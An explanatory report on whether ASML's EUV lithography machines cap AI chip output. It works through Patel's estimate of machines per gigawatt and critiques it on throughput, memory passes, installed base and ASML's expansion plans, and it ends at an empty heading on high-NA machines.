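# Do EUV machines limit AI chip production? Estimates and critiques

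## What EUV machines do and how an estimate of AI chip output is built

Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines print circuit patterns onto silicon using light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres. Chipmakers need them to make every leading AI chip and the processors in recent phones and laptops. The Dutch company ASML is the only manufacturer, and it ships only a few dozen a year. It shipped 48 in 2025, according to OC3D's *ASML targets 25%+ increase in EUV machine shipments* (2026). Evertiq's *ASML expects demand to outstrip supply in 2027 and 2028* (2026) reported in October that ASML's planned capacity for 2027 and 2028 will not fully meet customer demand.

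If nobody can make a leading AI chip without an EUV machine, the number of machines limits the number of AI chips. Several analysts have tried to estimate that limit. The calculation takes a few multiplications, but most of the difficulty is in choosing the numbers to multiply, which requires knowing roughly what happens inside a chip factory.

### How a machine prints a layer

Chipmakers build chips in layers on a wafer, a silicon disc 300 millimetres across. For each layer, they coat the wafer with photoresist, a chemical that changes where light strikes it. They then load the wafer into a lithography machine, which is essentially a projector (ASML, *Lithography principles*). The machine shines light at a mask, a stencil of that layer's pattern, and its optics shrink the image and focus it on the wafer. One exposure covers a field of at most 26 by 33 millimetres. The machine then shifts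 the wafer and prints the next field. ASML assumes 96 exposures per wafer when it rates the speed of one model. Afterwards, the wafer goes to other equipment for deposition, etching and cleaning before it returns for its next layer.

An EUV pass is one trip of a wafer through an EUV machine, during which every field on the wafer is exposed once. The estimate uses this unit throughout.

Most layers do not need EUV. A wafer of 3-nanometre chips has about 70 layers of lithography, of which about 20 are EUV, according to Dylan Patel, in *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*, a podcast interview of March 2026. (Patel founded SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor research firm.) Older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines print the rest. What separates the two groups is the fineness of the pattern, and the rule that governs it is the Rayleigh criterion:

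smallest feature = k₁ × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture

The numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the optics can focus. The factor k₁ depends on the process and cannot fall below 0.25 in a single exposure. The most advanced DUV machines use light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres and print features down to 38 nanometres, according to ASML's *Light & lasers*. ASML's *EUV lithography systems* lists a resolution of 13 nanometres for standard EUV machines, which have an aperture of 0.33, and 8 nanometres for the newer "high-NA" models, which have an aperture of 0.55. Both EUV resolutions imply a k₁ of a little over 0.3.

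A chipmaker can print features smaller than 38 nanometres with DUV by splitting one layer's pattern across two or more masks and exposing the wafer once for each, which is called multiple patterning. Every split adds process steps, which raise the cost and the chance of error. EUV can often print the same layer in one exposure. *ASML and TSMC Reveal More Details About 3nm Process Technology*, from Tom's Hardware, reports that Peter Wennink, then ASML's chief executive, gave this as the reason both logic chips (processors) and DRAM (ordinary working memory) were moving to EUV. So people who say a chip "needs" EUV partly mean that the alternative costs too much.

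Inside an EUV machine, a generator fires droplets of molten tin, each about 25 microns wide. One laser pulse flattens a droplet, and a stronger one vaporises it into a plasma that gives off EUV light. This happens 50,000 times a second. All gases absorb EUV light strongly, so its whole path to the wafer has to be kept in near-vacuum, according to IEEE's *Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography*. The optics are mirrors, and each absorbs roughly 40% of the light that reaches it, a Synopsys engineer told Semiconductor Engineering. Less than 5% of the light is left after six mirrors.

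This scarcity of light limits output, because a machine takes longer to process wafers that need more light. ASML rates one of its older models, the NXE:3400C, at 170 wafers an hour if the photoresist needs 20 millijoules per square centimetre, and at 135 if it needs 30.

### N5, N3 and N2

TSMC, a Taiwanese contract manufacturer, prints most of these wafers. It sells its manufacturing in process families, three of which matter for AI chips. The production dates below come from TSMC.

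| Family | Marketed as | Volume production | AI chips that use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| N5 (with N4, 4N and 4NP) | 5 and 4 nanometres | 2020 | Nvidia Hopper and Blackwell, Google TPU v6, Amazon Trainium2 |
| N3 (N3B, N3E, N3P and others) | 3 nanometres | 2022 | Nvidia Rubin, Google TPU v7, Amazon Trainium3, AMD MI350 |
| N2 | 2 nanometres | late 2025 | some of the dies in AMD's MI400 |

The numbers in names such as N5 are not measurements. On N5, the most closely spaced metal lines repeat every 28 nanometres and the transistor gates every 51 (Patel and Ahmad, 2022, *TSMC's 3nm Conundrum, Does It Even Make Sense?*). A newer family does fit more transistors in the same area. TSMC says N3E has about 1.6 times the logic density of N5.

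The newer families also use more EUV layers, though the number doesn't rise with every version. N5 uses up to 14. The first version of N3, now called N3B, used about 25, and some of those layers had patterns too fine to print in a single EUV exposure, so they needed two. For N3E, TSMC loosened the dimensions slightly, went back to one exposure on those layers, and reduced the total to 19. An estimate of chip output therefore has to account for which version of a process a chip uses.

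### The parts of an AI accelerator

An AI accelerator, such as an Nvidia GPU or a Google TPU, is a package of several chips. The research group Epoch AI tracks three components, described in its *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026). One is the logic die, which does the computing. TSMC cuts each finished logic wafer into dozens of dies, some of which fail.

High-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is DRAM in vertical stacks, sits next to the logic dies. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make it. DRAM has far fewer layers than logic that are too fine for a single DUV exposure. Chen (2026) counts about ten in *Estimating EUV Production Wafer Throughput in 2026*, and memory makers use EUV on only some of them. SK Hynix uses four EUV layers in its 1b DRAM generation and five in the next generation, 1c. TrendForce reported that Samsung uses up to seven in its own 1c. For current HBM4 stacks,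 Samsung uses 1c and SK Hynix uses 1b, according to TrendForce (2026). A memory wafer thus takes perhaps a quarter as many EUV passes as a logic wafer. But Chiam, Xie and Wang (2026) estimate in *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* that HBM needs roughly three times as many wafers per bit as ordinary DRAM.

The third component is the packaging that joins the other two. TSMC's packaging process, CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate), places the logic dies and HBM stacks side by side on an interposer, a thin piece of silicon that carries dense, short wiring between them. That wiring is coarse enough for older lithography, so CoWoS itself uses no EUV.

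A part's cost is a poor guide to how much EUV it uses. Epoch AI estimates that by the end of 2025, memory made up 63% of the four big US chip designers' spending on components, and logic dies only about 13 or 14%.

### The estimate, step by step

SemiAnalysis counts wafers by process family and customer, and in Patel's calculation it also counts EUV machines and passes. Epoch AI works back from chip sales to the logic wafers, HBM and CoWoS capacity that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon used. Scenario forecasters, who write timelines of how AI might develop, usually count total computing power or gigawatts of data centres and take chip output as an input.

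AI companies plan data centres by the electricity they draw, so analysts also measure AI chips in gigawatts, a unit of power. "A gigawatt of AI chips" means enough accelerators, along with their supporting processors and networking chips, to fill a one-gigawatt data centre.

The estimate then goes like this:

1. Count the EUV machines at chipmakers' sites.
2. Find the passes each machine makes in a year. That is the wafers it exposes per hour while running, times its uptime (the fraction of hours in which it runs), times the 8,760 hours in a year.
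3. Find the passes that one gigawatt of AI chips needs. For each kind of wafer involved, multiply the number of wafers by the EUV passes each one takes, and add up the results.
4. Choose the AI share, meaning the fraction of all EUV passes that goes to AI chips. Phones, PCs and everything else take the remainder.
5. Multiply the total passes by the AI share and divide by the passes per gigawatt.

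As a formula:

gigawatts per year = machines × wafers per hour × uptime × 8,760 × AI share ÷ passes per gigawatt

This example uses invented numbers. If 100 machines each expose 100 wafers an hour with 80% uptime, one machine makes 100 × 0.8 × 8,760 = 700,800 passes a year, and all of them together make about 70 million. If a gigawatt of AI chips needs 40,000 logic wafers at 15 passes each and 100,000 memory wafers at 4 passes each, it takes 600,000 + 400,000 = 1 million passes. If AI gets half of all passes, AI chip output is about 35 million ÷ 1 million = 35 gigawatts a year.

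Because the formula only multiplies and divides, errors compound. If each of the five inputs is off by 20% in the direction that lowers output, the estimate falls from 35 gigawatts to 12, and if all five are off by 20% in the other direction, it rises to 91.

Some of the inputs are also hard to pin down. Yield, the fraction of dies that work, is included in the passes per gigawatt, since a factory with more failures needs more wafers for the same number of good chips. "Wafers per hour" can mean ASML's rating or what a factory achieves, and the gap may be wide. Chen tried to infer the real figure from an order for about 40 machines that SK Hynix disclosed in March 2026. If half of them serve the company's plan to add 100,000 wafers a month with five EUV layers each, those 20 machines make 500,000 passes a month, or 25,000 each, which is 43 wafers an hour at 80% uptime. Van Gerven reported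 that the current model is rated at over 220. The inference is shaky because it rests on a guess about how many of the machines serve that plan, and a company may well buy ahead of its needs. Still, it is a reason not to use ASML's rating in the formula.

The average machine's output also changes over time. Between 2019 and 2023, TSMC's count of EUV machines grew tenfold while its output of EUV wafers grew thirtyfold, according to company data in AnandTech's *TSMC Outlines Path to EUV Success*. A projection based on the machine count alone would have been too low by a factor of three. TSMC also reports that output per machine doubled, so its three figures are not fully consistent.

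### Installed base and yearly shipments

The first term in the formula is the installed base, which is all the EUV machines at chipmakers' sites. Machines keep working for many years after delivery, so the installed base determines how many chips the world can make in a year. Yearly shipments determine how fast that capacity grows, but readers often use them in the formula instead because they are the figure that ASML reports and newspapers print.

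In the invented example, suppose ASML delivers 20 more machines, raising capacity from 35 gigawatts a year to 42. Someone who entered 20 as the machine count would get 7 gigawatts and mistake the yearly increase for the whole world's capacity. The mistake is about as large with real numbers. Patel puts the installed base in early 2026 at 250 to 300 machines, several times a year's shipments.

New machines also take time to start adding to chip output. ASML assembles each one in the Netherlands, takes it apart, flies the pieces to the customer, and then rebuilds and tests it there. Patel says this takes many months, so a machine that ships in the autumn adds little to that year's output.

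### Ceilings, forecasts and the binding constraint

With the AI share set to 100%, the formula gives a ceiling, which is the most AI chip output possible while the other inputs hold. In the example it is 70 gigawatts a year. Nobody expects AI to take every pass, and Patel qualifies his own figure for 2030 with "assuming it's all allocated to AI, which it's not". A forecast needs a realistic AI share and some reason to think that nothing else will run short first. If the world then makes 20 gigawatts of AI chips, a forecast of 70 was wrong, though that output is consistent with a ceiling of 70. A ceiling is wrong only if output exceeds it, which can happen when machines get faster or chips come to need fewer passes than the estimate assumed.

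The EUV ceiling limits output in a given year only if the other inputs allow more. Suppose the machines allow 35 gigawatts, the supply of HBM allows 20 and packaging allows 25. Output is then 20 gigawatts, and doubling the number of EUV machines would add nothing, because HBM is the binding constraint, the input that limits the total. If memory makers supply enough HBM for 30 gigawatts, output rises only to 25, because packaging becomes the binding constraint.

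The tightest input has changed over time. Epoch AI dates the packaging bottleneck to late 2024 and early 2025, after which TSMC expanded its CoWoS packaging capacity and memory became the tightest input. Logic wafers were less of a limit in those years because AI companies could outbid phone makers for them. By March 2026, Chiam and colleagues counted N3 wafers among the biggest constraints, which they attributed to a lack of cleanroom space for equipment. Patel expects EUV machines to become the limit by 2028 or 2029. On this view, the bottleneck moves to inputs with longer lead times because the inputs that are quick to expand stop being scarce soon after someone pays for more of them. Amazon has built data centres in as little as eight months, while a chip factory takes two to three years.

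Analysts sometimes use "binding constraint" loosely. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components* calls logic wafers, CoWoS and HBM together "the binding physical constraints". This is reasonable shorthand because all three have been in short supply since 2023, though the scarcest one sets total output at any given time. EUV machines are not on the list because they are one step further up the supply chain, where they are used to make both logic wafers and HBM. Chip designers would experience a shortage of machines as a shortage of wafers or HBM, which they could easily mistake for the result of too little factory space. Some memory customers have reportedly offered to pay for both new production lines at SK Hynix and the EUV machines to go in them, seemingly to guard against either shortage.

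## Converting machines into gigawatts of AI chips

The best-known estimate using the formula is Patel's from March 2026, for Rubin, the GPU that Nvidia planned to release late that year. A gigawatt of Rubin chips takes about 55,000 N3 wafers, 6,000 N5 wafers and 170,000 DRAM wafers. At 20 EUV passes each, the N3 wafers need 1.1 million passes. The N5 and DRAM wafers bring the total to roughly 2 million.

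On the supply side, Patel assumes that a machine exposes about 75 wafers an hour and runs 90% of the time:

75 × 0.9 × 8,760 ≈ 591,000 passes a year

Two million divided by 591,000 is 3.4 machines per gigawatt, which Patel rounds to 3.5. Chipmakers had 250 to 300 machines in early 2026. Patel adds 70 for 2026, 80 for 2027 and slightly more each year up to 100 in 2030, for a total of about 700 by the end of the decade. At 3.5 machines per gigawatt, 700 machines can make 200 gigawatts of AI chips a year if every pass is used for AI chips.

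The calculation was prompted by the question of whether Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, could get the gigawatt a week he wants by 2030. That would need about 180 machines for 52 gigawatts a year, or 26% of the ceiling. Patel finds this reasonable, since OpenAI was already on course to get about a quarter of the Blackwell GPUs deployed in 2026. But Patel thinks Anthropic and Google each need about as much as Altman, and Elon Musk wants to put 100 gigawatts a year into space. Together the four come to 256 gigawatts a year, more than the ceiling. By comparison, Patel expects the United States to add about 20 gigawatts of data centre capacity in 2026.

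EUV machines cost far less than the data centres that depend on them. By Patel's figures, three and a half machines cost about $1.2 billion, while the gigawatt of data centre capacity they supply with chips each year costs about $50 billion. So if machines do run short, it will be because ASML can't build them fast enough, rather than because chipmakers can't afford them.

### The passes that go to memory

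Patel gives the total number of EUV passes and the number for N3 wafers, and the difference is about 900,000 passes for N5 and DRAM together. N5 uses up to 14 EUV layers, so 6,000 N5 wafers need at most 84,000 passes. That leaves about 816,000 for DRAM.

| Wafer type | Wafers per gigawatt | EUV passes per wafer | Total passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| N3 | 55,000 | 20 | 1,100,000 |
| N5 | 6,000 | 14 | 84,000 |
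| DRAM | 170,000 | 4.8 (by subtraction) | 816,000 |
| All | 231,000 | | 2,000,000 |

DRAM therefore takes about 41% of the passes. An estimate that counted only logic wafers would put the ceiling far too high.

The figure of nearly five EUV passes per DRAM wafer agrees with published layer counts. SemiWiki's summary of a 2022 ASML briefing gives about five EUV layers for DRAM, ten or more for 5-nanometre logic and about 20 for 3-nanometre logic. If each DRAM wafer has four EUV layers, as SK Hynix's do, a gigawatt of AI chips takes 1.9 million passes, and 700 machines could make about 220 gigawatts a year. With seven layers, Samsung's maximum, a gigawatt takes 2.4 million passes, and the same machines could make about 175 gigawatts a year.

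The number of EUV passes per DRAM wafer will probably rise. ASML (2025) told investors that its DRAM customers were adding EUV layers on their latest and future generations. In the 2022 briefing, ASML's Mike Lercel counted about eight critical layers on a DRAM wafer and thought some might eventually need more than one exposure, for up to ten passes in all. Ten passes per DRAM wafer would raise the total to 2.9 million passes per gigawatt and lower the ceiling to about 145 gigawatts. That ceiling is probably too low, because the generations that need more layers also fit more bits on a wafer, so a gigawatt of chips would need fewer DRAM wafers.

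### Rated and actual throughput

The ceiling is proportional to the number of wafers a machine exposes per hour, and Patel's figure for this is far from ASML's. ASML's *Strategic report*, part of its 2025 annual report, gives the current model, the NXE:3800E, a throughput of 220 wafers an hour. In the same report, chief executive Christophe Fouquet says 230. He may have meant a newer version, since an upgrade called PEP-E raises the machine's throughput from 220 to 230, according to Wccftech's *ASML Sees Memory Chip Orders Explode Past Logic for the First Time*.

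At 220 wafers an hour and 90% uptime, an EUV machine makes 1.73 million passes a year. At that rate, producing a gigawatt of AI chips a year takes only 1.15 machines, and 700 machines could make about 607 gigawatts a year, roughly three times Patel's ceiling.

The figure of 607 is too high to expect. Much of the 2030 fleet is already in place, and many of those machines are older and slower. *EUV Industrialization*, a set of ASML conference slides (Maas, Lercel and colleagues, 2023), lists ratings of 112, 135 and 160 wafers an hour for the three models before the NXE:3800E. The larger problem is that ASML rates its machines under favourable conditions: a clean light-collecting mirror, 96 full fields per wafer and a dose (the amount of light energy that reaches the photoresist) of 30 millijoules per square centimetre.

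Patel, Koch and Graphein (2023), in *ASML Dilemma*, explain that the required dose rises exponentially as features shrink, and that ASML has not increased the power of its light sources fast enough to keep up. The machine therefore has to move the wafer more slowly. ASML's ratings for the older NXE:3400C at 20 and 30 millijoules imply that the extra 10 millijoules add about 5.5 seconds per wafer. If that holds at higher doses, the same machine would expose only about 83 wafers an hour at 60 millijoules.

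Chipmakers protect certain masks with a pellicle, a thin membrane that keeps particles off the pattern but also reduces the light reaching the wafer. SemiWiki reported that pellicles let through a little over 90% of EUV light. An EUV mask is a mirror, so the light crosses the membrane twice, and a pellicle that lets through 90% on each pass blocks about 19% in total.

EUV machines are sometimes idle even when they are able to run. SemiWiki gives an availability of just under 90% for the EUV fleet in 2022 and about 93% for the NXE:3600D, then the newest model. The 90% uptime figure seems to come from there, but availability measures the hours in which a machine is able to run, including hours when no wafers are waiting, perhaps because another step is late. In Patel's calculation, the figure of 75 wafers an hour has to account for this lost time and for rework. When a printed layer fails inspection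 before etching, the factory can strip the photoresist and expose the wafer again, which uses a pass without adding to output.

Chipmakers can recover part of the loss. TSMC said that adjusting dose and photoresist had doubled its daily wafers per machine since 2019, according to Tom's Hardware's *How TSMC managed to increase efficiency of ASML's EUV tools*. The article also credits better scheduling and maintenance, but it labels much of its explanation as speculation, and TSMC has not published the details.

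The slides by Maas and colleagues contain the best public evidence of EUV machines' throughput in factories. ASML's count of wafers exposed on EUV machines rose from 59 million at the end of 2021 to 111 million at the end of 2022. The count must be of passes, since 52 million separate wafers in a year would be many times what the industry makes on EUV processes. The total number of machines shipped rose from 127 to 181 over the same year, which implies about 340,000 passes per machine in 2022, or 43 wafers an hour at 90% uptime.

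Output varies widely between machines. One machine exposed more than 2,900 wafers a day for a week, a rate that would exceed a million a year if sustained. In 2022, 51 machines exposed more than half a million wafers each, up from 15 the year before. Patel's figure of 591,000 wafers a year was well above the 2022 average, though busy machines could get near it.

| Basis | Passes per machine per year | Machines per gigawatt | Ceiling with 700 machines (GW a year) |
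|---|---|---|---|
| Average of machines shipped, 2022 | 340,000 | 5.9 | 119 |
| Patel, March 2026 | 591,000 | 3.4 | 207 |
| Best week of one machine in 2022, sustained | 1,060,000 | 1.9 | 370 |
| NXE:3800E rating at 90% uptime | 1,730,000 | 1.15 | 607 |

### A check against TSMC's output

A more recent estimate is possible for TSMC, which owns more EUV machines than anyone else. TSMC doesn't publish how many wafers it makes on each process, but it does publish each process's share of its wafer revenue. Epoch AI's *Methodology* divides the revenue for each process by an estimated price per wafer. For instance, N3 brought in $8.01 billion in the last quarter of 2025, which at $20,000 a wafer is about 400,000 wafers. The estimated price for N5 is $17,500 a wafer. For all of 2025, this gives 1.28 million N3 wafers and 2.17 million N5 wafers.

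The estimate's weak point is the wafer price, which TSMC and its customers don't disclose. Epoch AI uses a range of $17,000 to $22,000 per N3 wafer, which puts the year's N3 output at 1.16 to 1.50 million wafers. SemiAnalysis's count, which Epoch AI uses as a cross-check, is 1.19 million. Epoch AI suspects that its fixed price is a little low for some quarters, which would make its wafer counts too high.

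If each N3 wafer needs 20 passes and each N5 wafer needs 14, TSMC's output took about 56 million passes, with 26 million for N3 and 30 million for N5. At Patel's rate, about 95 machines could make that many passes. If N5 needs only ten passes per wafer, the bottom of the range in the 2022 briefing, 80 machines would be enough.

TSMC has many more than that, but Liang and Ke note in *TSMC now reportedly operates over half of global EUVs, weighs high-NA adoption* that neither TSMC nor ASML has disclosed the number. Tom's Hardware gives 130 machines in mid-2024, 56% of the world's total, and "likely" around 200 by late 2025. The figure of 130 is plausible because it implies about 232 machines worldwide in mid-2024. Adding the 48 that ASML shipped in 2025 gives 280, even without shipments from the second half of 2024. That total roughly supports the 250 to 300 in Patel's calculation.

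The estimate of 200 EUV machines at TSMC looks too high. ASML expected in mid-2025 to ship about as many EUV machines that year as in 2024, so it probably shipped around 70 in the year and a half after mid-2024. To reach 200, TSMC would have had to take nearly all of them, leaving almost none for SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron and Intel. If TSMC instead kept taking 56% of shipments, it had about 160 machines in mid-2025, and each made about 350,000 passes that year.

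That is very close to the worldwide average for 2022, and to the 300,000 a year that Chen inferred from SK Hynix's order. All three are well below 591,000. The TSMC figure surely understates what its machines did, because the 56 million leaves out every pass that produced no N3 or N5 revenue in 2025. TSMC was exposing N2 wafers throughout its preparations for volume production late that year, and a wafer can take up to six months to become finished chips. Development and test wafers also need passes, as does N7+, an older process with some EUV layers.

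The machines behind the 2022 average were mostly slower models. Assuming they were rated at 135 to 160 wafers an hour, an NXE:3800E that reached the same fraction of its own rating would make about 470,000 to 550,000 passes a year. Seven hundred such machines could make 165 to 195 gigawatts of AI chips. Past practice therefore supports a ceiling slightly below Patel's, and an even lower one while older machines remain in the fleet. But chipmakers had less reason to push every machine to its limit in 2022 than they would in a shortage of EUV capacity, and Patel leaves out, "for simplicity's sake", the faster models that ASML plans. On balance, 75 wafers an hour looks like a fair guess for a 2030 fleet, unlike the rated 220.

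### What N2 changes

The calculation is for Rubin, but by 2030 many AI chips will be made on newer processes. Patel said in March 2026 that N2 was so far suitable only for mobile chips and that AI chips would follow, although AMD has chosen N2 for some MI400 dies.

Apple used most of TSMC's N3 capacity in 2025 and is moving to N2. This frees N3 wafers for AI chips, but it doesn't free the same number of EUV passes, because making Apple's phone processors on N2 also takes EUV passes. A shortage of N3 wafers could therefore ease while EUV passes stayed just as scarce.

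AI chips on N2 may also need more machine time per wafer. TSMC has not published an EUV layer count for N2. Futurum's *ASML Q4 FY 2025 Earnings* reports that ASML expects logic layers to increase again at A14, the generation after N2, and more notably at A10. If the main logic wafers needed 25 passes instead of 20 and nothing else changed, a gigawatt would take 2.3 million passes and Patel's ceiling would fall to about 180 gigawatts a year.

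Counting passes also becomes less reliable on these processes. When a chipmaker splits a very fine layer across two exposures, each needs a lower dose and so takes less time than a single high-dose exposure. A formula that counts the layer as two passes at a fixed number of wafers per hour would therefore overstate the machine time. Patel and colleagues calculate that two such passes on a standard EUV machine cost less than one exposure on a high-NA machine. A gigawatt of N2 chips should also do more computing than a gigawatt of N3 chips, so a lower ceiling in gigawatts needn't mean less computing.

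### Yearly and cumulative totals

Other forecasters have built on Patel's estimate. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, written for a scenario about Europe's position in AI, states that about 700 EUV machines could in theory produce 780 to 870 gigawatts of AI chips from 2026 to 2031. This is almost the same estimate as Patel's 200 gigawatts a year, but added up over six years.

The table below reconstructs the calculation. It starts with 275 machines, the middle of Patel's range, and assumes deliveries of 85 in 2028 and 95 in 2029, which Patel doesn't specify. For each year, it counts only machines delivered before the year begins and assumes every EUV pass is used for AI chips.

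| Year | Machines at start of year | Ceiling for that year (GW) | Running total (GW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 275 | 79 | 79 |
| 2027 | 345 | 99 | 177 |
| 2028 | 425 | 121 | 299 |
| 2029 | 510 | 146 | 444 |
| 2030 | 605 | 173 | 617 |
| 2031 | 705 | 201 | 819 |

Starting from 250 or 300 machines gives a total of about 775 or 860, close to the published range. The table shows that Patel's 200 gigawatts a year fits 2031 better than 2030, because the last hundred machines arrive during 2030.

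Europe 2031 then halves the total, assuming that AI gets 50% of EUV capacity, and arrives at 390 to 430 gigawatts. It forecasts that the world will have about 370 gigawatts of AI computing by 2031. It adapts this from the AI Futures Project's forecast of 435 gigawatts by 2030, published in April 2025 with the scenario *AI 2027*, but expects slower growth, mainly because of EUV.

The 370 gigawatts is the total for all AI chips in data centres at that time. About 30 gigawatts already existed at the start of 2026, so the forecast requires around 340 gigawatts of new chips over the six years, plus replacements for any that operators retire. The 340 gigawatts is about 42% of the cumulative ceiling. Comparing the 370 total with Patel's 200 gigawatts a year would wrongly suggest that the forecast was impossible.

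But the margin depends on throughput. If each machine averaged only 340,000 passes a year, as in 2022, half of EUV capacity would yield 230 to 260 gigawatts over the period, and the forecast would need about 70% of all passes. Capacity could also be tight in a particular year even if the total is sufficient, because machines delivered in 2030 can't make chips for 2026. Europe 2031 puts current growth at about 2.2 times a year, which would add 36 gigawatts in 2026. That is 46% of the year's ceiling at Patel's throughput and 77% at the 2022 average.

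At the end of its forecast, by contrast, Europe 2031 expects fewer AI chips than the machines could make. It expects growth to slow to 1.25 times a year by 2031, which would add about 75 gigawatts, while the machines could make 200 gigawatts of chips. EUV can explain such a sharp slowdown only if phones, PCs and other products still use well over half of the EUV passes, or if the machines produce much less than Patel assumes.

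## How far the ceiling can rise: more machines, faster machines and substitutes

Patel calculates the ceiling by assuming that ASML's output will grow slowly, from 70 machines in 2026 to 100 in 2030. Patel expects slow growth because the machines are extremely hard to build and the companies that supply the parts didn't believe AI would need so many machines.

An EUV machine has four main parts. Cymer, an ASML subsidiary in San Diego, makes the light source. A plant in Connecticut makes the stage that moves the mask, and European factories make the wafer stage and the optics. The two stages move in opposite directions at about nine times the acceleration of gravity, yet each layer has to line up with the one below to within about 3 nanometres. The German company Carl Zeiss makes the most important optics. By Patel's rough count, each machine needs 18 of them, so raising output from 60 machines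 a year to 100 means making 1,800 instead of 1,080. Patel guesses that fewer than a thousand people at Zeiss do this work, and they take a long time to train.

Doubts about demand add to the delay. OpenAI and Anthropic may know how many chips they want, but according to Patel, Nvidia plans for slightly fewer, and some companies further down the supply chain plan for half as many.

Those doubts faded during 2026. In April, ASML (2026) expected to ship at least 60 standard machines that year and at least 80 in 2027, close to Patel's figures. In its July results, ASML (2026) raised the 2026 figure to about 65, planned 30% more capacity for 2027 and was investigating another 30% for 2028. Benzinga's *ASML Holding Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2026) reports that the investor call used the resulting figures, which would be about 85 machines in 2027 and 110 in 2028. ASML might pass Patel's 2030 figure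 in 2028.

On that call, finance chief Roger Dassen said 85 was a fair balance between what customers wanted and what ASML and its suppliers could do. By October, ASML expected its plans for both years to fall short of demand and was looking for ways to add more than 30% in 2028. Evertiq reported that some customers were asking to place orders for 2029 and even 2030.

In the July release, these percentages apply to "low-NA" EUV machines, ASML's name for the standard ones. The release gives the same percentages separately for immersion DUV machines, the most advanced DUV type, of which ASML expected to ship about 130 in 2026. The percentages don't cover high-NA machines.

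ASML says it can reach 110 machines a year in its existing cleanrooms, as *ASML signals pricing power and a two-year capacity sprint* (Hsiao, 2026) also reports. *ASML determined not to be a bottleneck again in the chip upswing* (van Gerven, 2026) reports that ASML is now using an expansion it prepared during the pandemic, when it could meet only about half of demand at the peak. So Patel was too pessimistic about ASML's own factories. It is less clear how far Zeiss and the other suppliers can expand, and output above 110 machines a year may need new buildings. ASML began building a second large campus in Eindhoven on 8 September, according to *ASML explores capacity expansion beyond 30 pct increase for 2028* (Xinhua, 2026).

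### What more shipments do to the installed base

The table below compares Patel's forecast with two versions of ASML's plans. In one, shipments grow by 30% a year until 2028 and then stay level. In the other, the growth continues to 2030. All three start from 275 machines, and Patel's column reuses the earlier guesses for 2028 and 2029.

| | Patel | 30% growth to 2028 | 30% growth to 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
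| Shipped in 2026 | 70 | 65 | 65 |
| Shipped in 2027 | 80 | 85 | 85 |
| Shipped in 2028 | 85 | 110 | 110 |
| Shipped in 2029 | 95 | 110 | 143 |
| Shipped in 2030 | 100 | 110 | 186 |
| Installed base at end of 2030 | 705 | 755 | 864 |
| Ceiling at 3.5 machines per gigawatt (GW a year) | 201 | 216 | 247 |

If growth continues to 2030, ASML ships 86% more machines that year than Patel expects, but the installed base is only 23% larger because most of its machines arrived in earlier years, including 275 before 2026. If growth stops in 2028, the installed base is only 50 machines larger than Patel expects, which is no more than the uncertainty about how many machines exist today.

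The effect on chips made during 2030 is smaller still. If we count only the machines in place when the year begins, the ceiling for 2030 is 173 gigawatts on Patel's forecast, 184 if growth stops in 2028 and 194 if it continues. Faster growth matters more in the following decade. Shipping 186 machines a year would raise the ceiling by 53 gigawatts every year, compared with 29 for shipping 100.

To reach 300 gigawatts a year solely by adding machines, chipmakers would need 1,050 of them by the end of 2030. If ASML ships a total of 150 in 2026 and 2027, it would have to ship about 208 a year from 2028 to 2030, more than three times its 2026 output. Patel's assumption that supply is nearly fixed is roughly right for the installed base in 2030, although it was wrong for yearly shipments.

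### Faster machines

ASML's new machines are also getting faster. Dassen told investors that shipping 30% more machines in 2027 would add about 45% more wafer capacity than the 2026 shipments do. This is because ASML will have stopped selling the older NXE:3600D, as it is running out of the Zeiss optics that only this model uses. The NXE:3800F, the successor to the current NXE:3800E, has a planned rating of 260 wafers an hour, up from 230. ASML will introduce it in small quantities in 2027 and ship more from 2028, according to *ASML Holding NV* (2026), a transcript of its October results interview.

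Chipmakers can also buy upgrades for machines they already have. ASML (2026) said in July that many of these upgrades are mainly software, so installing them takes little machine time. Its revenue from servicing and upgrading installed machines was €3.3 billion in the third quarter, €400 million more than it had forecast, and it credited upgrades for most of the difference. Upgrades could raise output sooner than new machines, since they apply to hundreds of machines at once. The sales figures include DUV machines and don't measure how many extra wafers the upgrades produce.

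The effect of faster machines on the ceiling depends on what Patel's figure of 75 wafers an hour represents. If it is what an NXE:3800E achieves in a factory today, and newer models improve on it in proportion to their rated speeds, an NXE:3800F would expose about 85 wafers an hour. If 330 of the 755 machines in 2030 were NXE:3800Fs, the ceiling would then rise from 216 to about 228 gigawatts a year.

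But 75 is well above what the average machine achieved in 2022. If the 275 older machines have an average rating of 160 wafers an hour, the whole fleet's average rating would be about 216 in 2030. If chipmakers got only the same fraction of the rated speed as they did in 2022, the fleet could make only roughly 175 to 205 gigawatts of AI chips a year, and the industry would need the faster models just to reach Patel's ceiling.

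A stronger light source may bring a larger improvement. ASML announced on 23 February 2026 that it had developed one (CGTN, 2026). It produces 1,000 watts of EUV light instead of 600, and ASML's Michael Purvis told Reuters that it can sustain this under the conditions customers require (Evertiq, 2026). ASML's Teun van Gogh expected machines to process about 330 wafers an hour by 2030, but in April ASML gave the date as 2031. The demonstration was a proof of concept. *ASML hits 1,000 W in EUV source proof of concept* (van Gerven, 2026) reports a projection of 400 to 500 wafers an hour eventually.

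ASML will probably need faster stages as well as a brighter light source to go from 220 wafers an hour to 330. That increase would cut the time per wafer from 16.4 seconds to 10.9. Raising the source's power from 600 watts to 1,000 cuts exposure time by 40%, so exposure would have to take 13.6 seconds today for light alone to save those 5.5 seconds. That would leave less than 3 seconds for everything else, such as moving and aligning the wafer. On the older NXE:3400C, the throughput ratings at different doses imply that everything else takes about 10 seconds.

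The stronger source should help most on layers that need a high dose, because exposure takes up more of the machine's time on those layers. As features shrink, chipmakers may use some of the extra light to raise the dose further instead of to process wafers faster.

If all 755 machines had a rating of 330 and their real output rose in proportion, the ceiling would be about 310 gigawatts a year. That can't happen by 2030 on ASML's schedule, but it could happen later if older machines can take the new source. TechSpot reports that the new source is compatible with ASML's existing hardware architecture, but that doesn't mean ASML will fit it to machines already in factories.

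### High-NA machines

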